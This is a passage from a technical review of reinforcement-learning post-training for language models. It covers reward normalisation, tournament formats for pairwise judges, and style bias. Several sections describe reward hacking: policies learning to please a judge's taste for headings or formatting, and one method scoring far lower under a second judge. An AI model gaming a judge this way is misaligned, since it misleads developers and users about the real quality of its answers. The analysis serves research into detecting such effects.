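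Another option, used by REINFORCE++, is to divide by one standard deviation computed over the whole training batch, typically 1,024 answers or more. The basic version draws one answer per prompt and subtracts the batch mean before dividing. A second version draws several answers per prompt and subtracts each group's mean instead. A multiplier applied to every reward still cancels, but a prompt whose answers have similar rewards keeps its small advantages.

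The developer can also divide by a fixed number, such as the average deviation measured before training. The advantages then start at a convenient size, and no later group or batch can change the scale. A compromise is to divide by a running average. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), a paper on vision models, keeps one running deviation for all questions and moves it 1% of the way toward each new question's deviation. Doubling c would enlarge the advantages at first, but the running deviation would complete about half of its adjustment within 70 questions. The results differed from those with GRPO's scaling by no more than the variation between random seeds.

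Group ordinal policy optimisation (Choi, Saha and colleagues, *GOPO*, 2026) uses only the order of the rewards. It gives the best answer in a group +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between.

The table shows the advantage of the top answer in the two example groups. The REINFORCE++ row assumes a batch of only these two groups.

| Method | Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 | Rewards 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | Effect of doubling c |
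|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.22 | 1.22 | None |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | 0.05 | Doubles |
| RLOO | 0.75 | 0.075 | Doubles |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | 1.72 | 0.17 | None |
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Doubles |
| GOPO | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |

### What the experiments found

The cleanest test of dividing by the standard deviation used mathematics problems. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on batches of 128 problems, with eight answers to each, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Removing the division from batch normalisation made training more stable and more effective on easy problems, but made little difference on hard ones.

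They explain that on easy problems the policy soon gets nearly everything right, so the standard deviation of the rewards becomes very small and the gradients very large. Advantages can reach 32 in a batch of 1,024, but not in a group of eight. If 99.5% of the answers in the batch are right, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −14. Using the batch deviation therefore protects against exaggerated differences within a prompt, but it can produce very large updates when almost every answer in the batch gets the same reward.

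In a second comparison, Liu, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean from each reward and divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Using the batch standard deviation worked better for both model sizes. All of these runs rewarded correct answers, so they show how normalisation affects stability but not how much it amplifies a judge's style bias.

Hu and colleagues come closer to that question. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preferences. They then tested the policies on a chat benchmark:

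| Method | Answers per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

During training, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ had a much smaller KL. Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO was hacking the reward model. The final results give this little support, since the scores were practically equal and GRPO's answers were only 3% longer. The faster rise in KL could instead reflect a lower effective KL coefficient. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, yet it produced the longest answers and the lowest score, so omitting that step doesn't necessarily prevent padding.

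REINFORCE++ overfitted less than GRPO in a deliberately extreme test. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of the next year's problems on the first attempt. REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the new ones. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO solved 0.4% of the new problems and REINFORCE++ solved 40%. On a task where a model learned to solve mathematical problems using Python, the version of REINFORCE++ with a group mean averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. That version also estimated the KL penalty differently from GRPO, so normalisation may not account for the whole improvement.

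Using ranks has sped up training. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GOPO, a rank-based method, using eight answers per prompt and a reward model. GPT-5 then compared the models' answers with those of GRPO-trained models after the same number of steps. With the largest model, GOPO won 52 to 61% of comparisons on summarisation and 46 to 59% on general chat, depending on the step and sampling temperature. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

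Part of that speed probably comes from larger updates. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO, but under GOPO it is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

or 1.7 with eight answers. Choi and colleagues show that the KL divergence produced by one small step grows with the square of the gradient, and they report that GOPO's KL rises more steeply. As with PAR, a comparison at equal KL would be a cleaner test.

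Choi and colleagues argue for ranks because reward models learn which answer is better more reliably than they learn how much better it is. But ranks remove the evidence that two answers are nearly equal. With rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.73, −0.69 and 1.41, while GOPO gives −2, 0 and +2, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.49. If a judge slightly but consistently prefers headings, ranks give that slight preference the same weight as a large one.

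For a style-biased judge with finely graded rewards, the arithmetic favours subtracting the group mean and then scaling by a fixed multiplier or the batch standard deviation. The experiments support this choice for its stability, but none measured style bias with everything else held equal.

### When the win reward is one term among several

Normalisation cancels a multiplier only if the multiplier applies to the whole reward. Many developers add other terms to the reward, such as a length penalty or a check that the answer follows a required format. The size of c then determines how much winning counts relative to those terms.

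Suppose answer A wins 80% of its comparisons and has a length penalty of 0.3, while answer B wins 40% and has no penalty. Their rewards are 0.8c − 0.3 and 0.4c.

| Win reward c | Reward of A | Reward of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | B |

Training favours the better-liked answer when c is above 0.75 and the shorter one when c is below it. Doubling both c and the penalty would change nothing under group normalisation.

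Group normalisation also makes the switch abrupt. A trails by 0.004 at c = 0.74 and leads by 0.004 at c = 0.76. If the group contains only these two answers, A's advantage jumps from −1 to +1 between the two settings. If only the mean were subtracted, it would move from −0.002 to +0.002, and the policy would barely respond to either.

The balance between reward terms had a clear effect in GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, who subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward-model score for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest one, although the penalty also changed other behaviour. A coefficient of 4 or 8 would be too large for a win reward of 1, because 100 extra tokens would subtract several times what a win adds. A developer who switches from scores to win probabilities therefore has to reset every other coefficient.

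Normalisation can also shift the balance between reward terms when one of them depends on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* combined a reward for the best answer with a bonus for diversity. At one group size, the predicted share of the best answer was 87.5% without dividing by the deviation and 68.6% with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 69.5%. The size and direction of the shift depended on the number of answers in the group.

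One remedy, the idea behind GDPO, is to normalise each term separately within the group and then add the results. In the two-answer example, A gets +1 for winning more often and −1 for length, and B gets the reverse. With equal weights, the two terms cancel. If the developer gives winning a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, A's total is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. Both results hold at every value of c. The weights, rather than c, now set how much winning counts relative to length, and their meaning no longer depends on the units of each term.

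Normalising each term separately brings back the earlier problem for all of them. For example, answers of 300, 301 and 302 words get the same length advantages as answers of 100, 300 and 500 words. A term that barely varies between answers to the same prompt should usually count for little, but this method gives it full weight.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, scale rewards by their known ranges and turn off division by the standard deviation. They give each answer a rubric score, a score from code that checks explicit requirements, and an overall mark out of 10. They put all three on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging, so that the mark out of 10 does not dominate. If every answer gets an overall mark of 7 or 8, that mark separates the answers by at most 0.1 before weighting.

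Training on this reward raised four models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Weng and colleagues used the same normalisation setting throughout, so the gains provide little evidence of the setting's effect.

The KL penalty is also an added term when it is part of the reward, as in the basic form of REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 for this method instead of 0 and 1. This change doubles both rewards and then subtracts 1 from each. The doubling changes the optimal policy because it doubles c/β, while the subtraction leaves it unchanged. However, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that such shifts can influence learning when data are limited.

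### Learning rate and clipping

With plain gradient descent, no normalisation and no KL penalty, doubling c is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. Each update is twice as large, and for small steps the KL divergence per step is about four times as large. If the loss includes a KL penalty, doubling c moves the optimum, because it doubles the reward term but not the pull back towards the reference policy. Doubling the learning rate scales both, so it changes the speed of training but not the optimum.

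The optimiser can cancel c even when the advantages still contain it. Adam and its variants, which are common in language-model training, divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the reward is the only term in the loss, this division cancels a constant multiplier almost completely. A developer who uses Dr. GRPO with β at zero may therefore double c and see no change. Adam doesn't remove the differences between prompts, because it acts on the gradient of the whole batch. A cap on gradient size cancels c in a similar way once c is large enough for every update to hit the cap.

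PPO and GRPO also clip the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. When the advantage is positive, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes an upper limit such as 1.2. When the advantage is negative, the same happens below a lower limit. These limits do not depend on c. A larger win reward can move tokens to the limit in fewer steps, but extra reward then has no effect on them until the policy generates new answers.

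With small steps, few tokens reach the clipping limits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that clipping with fixed limits then leaves the main course of training unchanged. In the runs by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the clipping rate was only about 0.3% for models without instruction training. Clipping is therefore not a reliable way to contain a win reward that is too large.

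## How tournament formats turn small advantages into rewards

Group normalisation removes a common multiplier on the rewards, but not the effect of the rule that turns wins into rewards. When a policy samples eight answers to a prompt, the developer chooses which pairs the judge compares and how much reward an answer gets for winning one, three or all of its comparisons. These choices affect how strongly training responds to a judge's slight preference for a style, and how many judge calls each prompt needs.

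### The formats and their costs

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of answers. An answer's reward is its share of wins or its rank by wins. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts the results into Elo ratings and uses those as rewards. Elo ratings are on a log-odds scale, so they give consistent wins the same extra weight as Bradley-Terry scores do.

Comparing every answer with one anchor takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, but it does little to show which of two answers is better when both beat the anchor comfortably.

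In single elimination, the loser of each comparison drops out, so eight answers need seven comparisons to pick a winner. A random draw pairs the two best answers in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best answer then finishes in the bottom half. Seeding reduces this risk by roughly ranking the answers beforehand and keeping the strongest apart in the early rounds. Double elimination removes an answer only after its second loss.

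A Swiss tournament doesn't eliminate any answers. Each round pairs answers with the same number of wins so far, and a tournament of eight answers has three rounds. Ties in the final ranking go to the answer whose opponents won more matches.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 answers | Comparisons for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, one each | 4 | 8 |
| Anchor | 7 | 15 |
| Single elimination, random draw | 7 | 15 |
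| Swiss | 12 | 32 |
| Single elimination, seeded with an anchor | 14 | 30 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. The row with the fewest judgments comes from *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which splits the answers into random pairs, judges each pair in both orders and leaves tied pairs out of the update. It also adjusts the winners' rewards for length.

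The draw matters even more when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a round robin gives all three the same number of wins against each other, but an elimination bracket favours whichever one avoids the opponent that beats it. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore ranks 20 models using a round robin and a Bradley-Terry fit. It also proposes a Swiss-style scheme that needs fewer matches, because the number each new model plays grows only logarithmically with the number of models already ranked.

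### How the prizes set the scale

Once the tournament is over, the developer has to convert the results into rewards. One method spaces the rewards evenly by rank, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. Another gives a point for every match won in a bracket. A third gives a reward to the champion and nothing to the rest. After group normalisation, eight answers receive these advantages:

| Finish | Evenly spaced ranks | A point per win | Champion only |
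|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 1.53 | 2.02 | 2.65 |
| Runner-up | 1.09 | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Semi-final losers | 0.65 and 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| First-round losers | −0.22 to −1.53 | −0.83 | −0.38 |

The squared advantages average 1 in every column, so the three methods divide the same total differently. Rewarding only the champion raises its advantage by almost three quarters compared with evenly spaced ranks, and gives the runner-up the same penalty as the worst answer.

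As with GOPO, the margin of victory doesn't matter, so the top-ranked answer gets an advantage of 1.53 even if it won narrowly. When eight answers are equally good, one still ranks first, and the judge's style preferences and chance determine which one. If the judge can declare ties and the developer counts each tie as half a win, eight indistinguishable answers can all get the same reward and an advantage of zero.

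Suppose one of the eight answers has attractive styling and wins 55% of its matches, while the other seven are plain and evenly matched. In a round robin, the styled answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average. To win a three-round bracket, it must win three matches in a row, which happens 0.55³ = 16.6% of the time. If all eight answers were evenly matched, each would win the bracket 12.5% of the time. An advantage of 5 percentage points per match therefore makes the styled answer a third more likely to win the bracket.

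The bracket doesn't necessarily push the policy harder towards style, because the expected update depends on the average advantage, and the styled answer still loses five brackets out of six. The next table gives the average advantage of one distinctive answer among seven plain ones, for three levels of preference. The 65% and 90% columns use the win rates from the earlier example of better content and a strong style feature. The round-robin figures are approximate.

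| Format and prize | Wins 55% | Wins 65% | Wins 90% | 90% column ÷ 65% column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin, share of wins | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.3 |
| Swiss, a point per win | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Single elimination, a point per win | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.48 | 3.3 |
| Single elimination, champion only | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 4.0 |

For a slight preference, the round robin gives about twice the average push of a bracket, because chance affects 28 comparisons less than seven. For a strong preference, the champion-only bracket gives the largest push. The last column shows the resulting weight of style relative to quality. If better content wins 65% of its matches and a style feature wins 90%, the style feature counts 2.3 times as much as better content in a normalised round robin and 4.0 times as much when only the champion earns a reward. The log-odds reward gives a ratio of 3.5,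 which is lower than the champion-only ratio.

Choosing a prize is therefore like choosing between probability and score. A top-heavy prize favours whatever the judge prefers most consistently, so if matched pairs show that the judge is most consistent about style, the developer should avoid champion-only prizes.

### Repetition removes noise and leaves bias

Developers often repeat comparisons to make the results more reliable. Suppose the judge's verdicts vary between readings, and the styled answer wins 55% of them. It wins a best-of-nine match 62% of the time and a best-of-99 match about 84% of the time. In a bracket, using best-of-nine matches instead of single readings raises its chance of winning from 16.6% to 24%, almost twice what it would be without the style advantage.

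Repeating a round robin has a similar effect under group normalisation. The styled answer's share of wins stays near 55% and the others settle near 49%, but repetition reduces noise, so rewards are divided by a smaller standard deviation. The styled answer's average advantage is 0.26 with one verdict per pair and about 0.74 with nine. With unlimited repetition it approaches 2.65, the same as if it were the champion every time.

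The same arithmetic applies to an answer that wins 55% of the time because it is better, since repeated comparisons strengthen any consistent preference. This becomes a problem when a group contains both better answers and styled ones. If a better answer wins 53% of its matches against plain answers and a styled answer wins 55%, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the styled answer wins 52% of its matches against the better one. The better answer often ranks higher by luck when there are few comparisons, but with enough of them it nearly always finishes behind the styled answer.

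Repeating a comparison can't correct a biased verdict if the judge gives the same verdict every time. New opponents help somewhat, because they average out quirks of particular pairings, but a judge's preference for bold type still helps a bolded answer against every plain opponent.

### The case for comparing answers

Much of the interest in tournaments comes from dissatisfaction with pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades each answer by itself. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that plan trips and write research reports using search tools. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and the judge's scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. For one query, they graded the same answers repeatedly and found that each answer's score varied between gradings about as much as scores varied between answers. Since the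 spread between answers includes this noise, such scores contain very little information about which answer is better, yet group normalisation turns the noise into full-sized advantages.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, add that a policy may learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic parts of a rubric first. Once every answer scores well on them, those parts no longer separate the answers, and harder qualities such as the use of evidence get neglected. A comparison doesn't need a stable scale, because the judge only decides which of two answers is better.

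Training results support comparing answers rather than scoring them separately, with some qualifications. Even with two answers per prompt, where every format reduces to one win and one loss, ArenaRL won 20.8% of its comparisons with a strong baseline on travel planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. With sixteen answers, it won 41.8%. But the pointwise judge read only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool use. The final evaluation covered reasoning and tool use too, so ArenaRL had trained on more of what it measured.

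Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write research reports, with eight answers per prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers against rubrics written in advance for each prompt. The methods used the same policy, judge, data and number of steps, but differed in how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. After one pass through the data (600 steps), five pointwise methods averaged 39.0 points on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, while all-pairs comparison scored 46.25. But after about two passes (1,100 steps), the pointwise method GDPO scored 50.71 and all-pairs comparison scored 50.57. GDPO normalises each rubric item separately, so pointwise scoring may be weaker partly because of how developers combine the scores.

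Comparison can also make style bias worse. A review of earlier work in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise judgments agree better with people but are more swayed by length and tone, whether the judge is a human or a language model. Pointwise scores, however, are easier to fool with adversarial answers. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested judges on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer in each pair has superficial appeal. GPT-4o mini identified the better answer 78% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 68% when it compared them. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 52% to 36%, well below chance, while GPT-4o lost only two points. The result reversed on the paper's other test set, where GPT-4o was right 69% of the time when comparing answers and 52% when scoring them separately.

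These findings are consistent with each other if seeing answers side by side makes every difference easier to see, including differences in presentation. In that case, comparison is most useful when the answers differ in substance and the judge is strong enough to notice the difference.

### Comparing the formats in training

Zhang and colleagues trained with each of the five main formats, using eight answers per prompt. Their own proposal was seeded single elimination. The policy first produces an anchor answer by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge compares the other seven answers with the anchor, and the resulting scores determine the seeds. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on through the bracket. Answers that drop out in the same round are ranked by their average scores, and the final ranks become evenly spaced rewards.

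The test set had 250 travel queries, 50 for each of five kinds of task. The last column below leaves out the task of searching for places near a location.

| Format | Average win rate | Without place search |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Anchor | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Swiss | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5% | 23.2% |
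| Round robin | 32.9% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeding is nearly as accurate as a round robin with half the comparisons. The overall averages support this, but almost all of the difference between formats comes from the 50 place-search queries, where the win rate ranged from 41% with the anchor to 70% with seeding. On the other four tasks, the anchor did slightly better than seeding while using half as many comparisons. If each query gave one independent verdict, an average of around 32% over 250 queries would have a standard error of about three points, so the test can't distinguish 32.5% from 32.9%.

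The number of answers had a larger effect than the format. With seeded elimination, going from eight to sixteen answers raised the average from 32.5% to 41.8%. Seeded elimination with sixteen answers needs 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin with eight.

Yang and colleagues placed answers in randomly drawn brackets and gave each answer a point for every round it won. They repeated the bracket several times with new pairings and added up the points. In their main version, the judge compared two answers at a time. In another, it compared four and advanced two, which takes three calls per repeat instead of seven. The judge ran at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so repeating a bracket helped mostly by creating new pairings rather than by rejudging the same pair.

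| Repeats of the bracket | Two at a time, 600 steps | Two at a time, 1,100 steps | Four at a time, 600 steps | Four at a time, 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |
| All pairs, for comparison | 46.25 | 50.57 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

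The main result is a score of 52.28 after one epoch, against 46.25 for all-pairs comparison, with 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. Three repeats gave the best two-at-a-time result at 600 steps but the worst at 1,100, whereas scores should rise smoothly and then level off if repetition works by removing noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs are at least as good an explanation.

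Picking the best of ten settings also makes the method look better than it is. The ten tournament settings average 47.1 at 600 steps and 51.8 at 1,100, each only about one point above all-pairs comparison. Training with three repeated brackets took 68 hours, compared with 89 for all pairs and about 11 for pointwise scoring. A single bracket needed fewer judge calls than pointwise scoring but still took 60 hours, so the number of calls doesn't reliably predict running time. One reason may be that every bracket call contains two long reports.

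The later paper *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite order of formats. It trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general queries, with eight answers to each, and compared its own adaptations of earlier methods under one shared judge. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 61.8 when each answer was rewarded for its share of wins in a round robin, and 61.5 when the rewards used only the ranks. It scored 57.8 with Tournament-GRPO. It scored 58.6 with an adaptation of ArenaRL, although that was also a round robin with rank-based rewards. The adaptation differed mainly in that the judge scored each answer, in both reading orders, instead of naming a winner. How the judge reports its preference seems to matter about as much as the format.

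The best pointwise method scored 56.1, below every comparison method. With a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the four comparison methods scored within 1.5 points of each other and at least 6.6 points above every pointwise method. Across the studies, comparing answers gives a larger and more consistent advantage than using any particular format.

Shen and colleagues' own method goes further by comparing every pair separately on each rubric item. It scored 63.0 but needed 112 judge calls per prompt. Asking for all of a pair's item verdicts in one call reduced the number of calls to 28 and the score to 62.2. Even then, the judge processed about seven times as many tokens as a pointwise judge.

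Formats differ less when the aim is only to pick the best answer. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a model chose among its own candidate solutions to chess problems. With GPT-5.2, accuracy on one task was 70.0% with single elimination, 70.3% with a Swiss tournament and 72.3% with double elimination. Eliminating the second-best answer early does more harm in training with ranks, which uses every place, than in selection, which uses only the winner.

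### What the evaluations can show about style

Language-model judges produced most of the results above, and the same model often judged both training and evaluation. If that judge is biased toward headings, the policy learns to add them during training and then scores higher for them in evaluation.

This effect could be large. ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning rose from 16.4% before reinforcement learning to 41.8% after it, an increase of 1.30 in log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a change of style that wins 79% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers would produce the whole increase. Lists won even more often than that in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. This doesn't mean that style explains ArenaRL's gains, but the win rates alone can't rule it out.

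Zhang and colleagues trained with Qwen3-Max as the judge and averaged its verdicts with Claude 4 Sonnet's for evaluation, so half of the evaluation came from the training judge. They report that the evaluation agreed with people 73.9% of the time, and argue that the gains therefore don't simply reflect the training judge's preferences. But this figure doesn't show which way the disagreements went. If people disagreed mostly by preferring the baseline's answers, the judges overstated the improvement. People may also share the judge's preference for polished answers, so agreement with them doesn't rule out a style bias.

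Other evidence from ArenaRL is harder to attribute to style. On research tasks, the trained policy produced a valid answer 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO and 32% before reinforcement learning. Most failures occurred because the model reached its length limit before finishing. ArenaRL also reports improved accuracy on map searches from a commercial service, which are scored with explicit metrics.

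The writing results are weaker evidence of better content. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, against 73.6 for GRPO, but its training rubric for writing gave 30% of the score to "language and style" and "clarity and readability", and the second explicitly rewards reader-friendly formatting. Although some of that is a legitimate part of good writing, a policy trained on this rubric is still likely to improve its presentation whether or not its arguments get better.

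A case study by Yang and colleagues shows how a bracket can magnify differences in polish. Two answers proposed a research method for studying poor sanitation in South African housing. The winning answer gave more concrete details about choosing participants and received the maximum tournament reward. The other was relevant and plausible but less well organised, with some garbled phrases, and received zero. The answers differed in both substance and style, and the rewards don't measure how much each contributed.

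To check whether their policies had merely learned to score well with the training judge, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score the policies saved after 600 steps. All four tournament policies they tested beat every other method, with scores of 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5 for all-pairs comparison, even though one of the four had trailed all-pairs comparison under the training judge. This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond a single judge. Three repeated evaluations gave almost identical scores, but they scored the same policies, so they don't show whether a second training run would give similar results.

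The new judge's scores also revealed a likely case of reward hacking. GRPO with separate scores for each rubric item was the best pointwise method according to the training judge, at 42.8, but the new judge gave it 24.2, the lowest score of any trained policy.

Both judges come from the Qwen family, however, and may have similar style biases. Adding a second judge can help detect a policy that exploits the first judge's peculiarities, but not a bias that both judges share. On HealthBench-Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, the differences between methods were much smaller. Tournament training scored between 51.1 and 52.5, all-pairs comparison scored 51.7, and the best pointwise method scored 50.6.

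Shen and colleagues also used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the judge in both training and evaluation. In their own method, they told the judge not to treat length or formatting as evidence of quality, which may reduce the bias but doesn't show how much remains. Compared with GRPO on pointwise scores, rewarding the share of wins in a round robin gained 19.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.9 on Arena-Hard v2, but only 0.4 on WildBench and 1.0 on WritingBench. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares two answers, much as the judge did in training. The policy may have improved in ways that only a side-by-side comparison can detect, or it may have learned what this judge favors in such comparisons.

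## What changes when the opponents are also learning

In a round robin or a bracket, each answer competes with other answers from the same policy, so the opponents improve as the policy does, whereas an anchor written before training stays the same. This difference affects how far a given win reward pushes the policy, including towards the style the judge favors.

### A fixed opponent and an equal one

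A small model makes the comparison easy to calculate. Suppose training can raise the average quality of the policy's answers by q and their average amount of styling by s. Before training, quality and styling are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and are independent of each other. Training moves the averages without changing the spread, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is (q² + s²)/2. The judge counts a unit of styling as half a unit of quality. Against an opponent with averages q′ and s′, the policy wins with probability

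p = σ( (q − q′) + 0.5 × (s − s′) )

and training maximises

c × p − (β/2) × (q² + s²)

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). Extra quality therefore earns c × p(1 − p) per unit, extra styling earns half as much, and the penalty pulls back with a force of βq on quality and βs on styling. These forces balance when

q = (c/β) × p(1 − p) and s = q/2

If the opponent is always the reference policy, then as the policy improves, its win rate p rises and the pressure on quality fades. The pressure starts at c/4 and falls to 0.15c once the policy wins 82% of the time. It also fades with any other anchor that the policy easily beats.

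If the opponents come from the current policy, they have the same average quality and style as its answers, so p stays at one half. The pressure stays at c/4 per unit of quality and c/8 per unit of style however good the answers get. The policy stops moving only when the penalty grows to match this pressure, at q = c/(4β) and s = c/(8β).

| c/β | Quality, fixed opponent | Style, fixed opponent | Win rate over reference | Quality, equals | Style, equals | Win rate over reference |
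|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 64% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 82% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 92% |
| 12 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 86% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 98% |

At small ratios, the choice of opponent hardly matters. At a ratio of 12, training against equally strong opponents produces about twice as much quality and twice as much styling. The win rate stays at 50% throughout that training, so the developer has to play the policy against a saved earlier copy to see any change.

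Training against either opponent adds half as much style as quality, so whether going further is good depends on how much the styling harms the reader. If it does no harm, training against equals is better at every ratio. If the harm instead grows with the square of the styling, so that an answer's value to the reader is q − s², then training against equals gives the highest value at a ratio of 8, and by 16 the answers are no better than before training. Against the fixed opponent, the value peaks at a ratio of about 28, and a win reward that is too large does much less damage.

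These numbers assume that the win probability depends only on the averages. If the judge applied the same formula to each pair of answers, the variation between answers would flatten the curve and reduce the pressure against equal opponents from c/4 to about 0.18c. The model also assumes that the judge's preference for styling never levels off, though a real judge's probably does. Quality and style have arbitrary units, so a ratio of 12 here doesn't correspond to any particular setting in a real run.

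### Prize spreads and giving up

Economists worked out the same mathematics for people competing for promotion. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, considered two workers who each invest in skill before a contest. A worker's output is skill plus luck, and the higher output wins a prize W₁ while the lower gets W₂. In equilibrium, each worker invests until

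marginal cost of skill = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

where g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. Only the spread between the prizes affects effort. In the training model, the spread is c, the marginal cost of quality is βq, and the logistic distribution has a density of 1/4 at zero, which gives βq = c/4 again. Both workers invest equally, so luck alone decides who wins, just as the policy's win rate against itself stays at 50%.

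In the labour market, competition between firms limits the spread. Lazear and Rosen show that when a firm's spread is so large that it induces more effort than the output is worth, a rival can attract its workers with a smaller one. A training run has no automatic limit of this kind. All the effort in their model is also productive, while a fifth of the advantage the policy builds up in the training model comes from styling.

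They also point out that trying to beat a fixed standard can create the same incentives as trying to beat another player. In the training model, when c/β is 8, a fixed opponent with a quality of 2 and a style of 1 would keep the policy at exactly those values. So the pressure fades against the reference policy because the trained policy pulls ahead of it. A developer who replaces the reference policy's answers with newer ones during training restores both the pressure and the extra styling.

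Matching the opponents can also stop being an equilibrium. At a ratio of 13, a policy that matches its opponents wins half the time, for an expected reward of 6.5β, but its KL penalty is 6.6β. A policy that stays at the reference wins only 1.7% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.22β, but it has no KL penalty and so does better overall. The threshold is a ratio a little above 12, where the best alternative is a policy very close to the reference that wins about 4% of the time.

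Lazear and Rosen find the same problem in their contests, which work only when chance plays a large enough part. When luck matters little, a small lead nearly guarantees the prize, so contestants keep raising their effort to beat each other until dropping out is better. A less noisy judge causes the same problem in training. If the judge's log-odds were twice as sensitive to every gap, the pressure would double and the equilibrium would fail at a ratio of about 3. Taking a majority vote over repeated readings can increase the judge's sensitivity in this way.

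Near the symmetric point, a small step backwards still lowers the objective, so gradient training with small steps would stay there even though a large step backwards would score higher.

### Preferences that run in circles

The breakdown above 12 happens partly because the model lets the policy do nothing except shift its averages. A real policy can mix any answers in any proportions. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that the game between two such policies, each with a KL penalty, has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither can do better by changing alone. Here both policies are the same, and they satisfy

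π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( (c/β) × P(y beats π*) ) / Z

This is the same as the earlier solution for a fixed opponent, except that an answer's win rate now depends on the policy we are solving for. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with the quantal response equilibrium of game theory, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

Munos and colleagues wanted a method that still makes sense when preferences form cycles, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent. A population can produce a cycle even if each person in it is consistent. Their example, restated in terms of style, has three answers (brief, detailed and heavily formatted) and three equally large groups of people. The first group prefers detailed to brief, the second prefers brief to formatted, and the third prefers formatted to detailed. Each group is indifferent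 about the other two pairs. Across all three groups, detailed beats brief, brief beats formatted and formatted beats detailed, each with probability 2/3.

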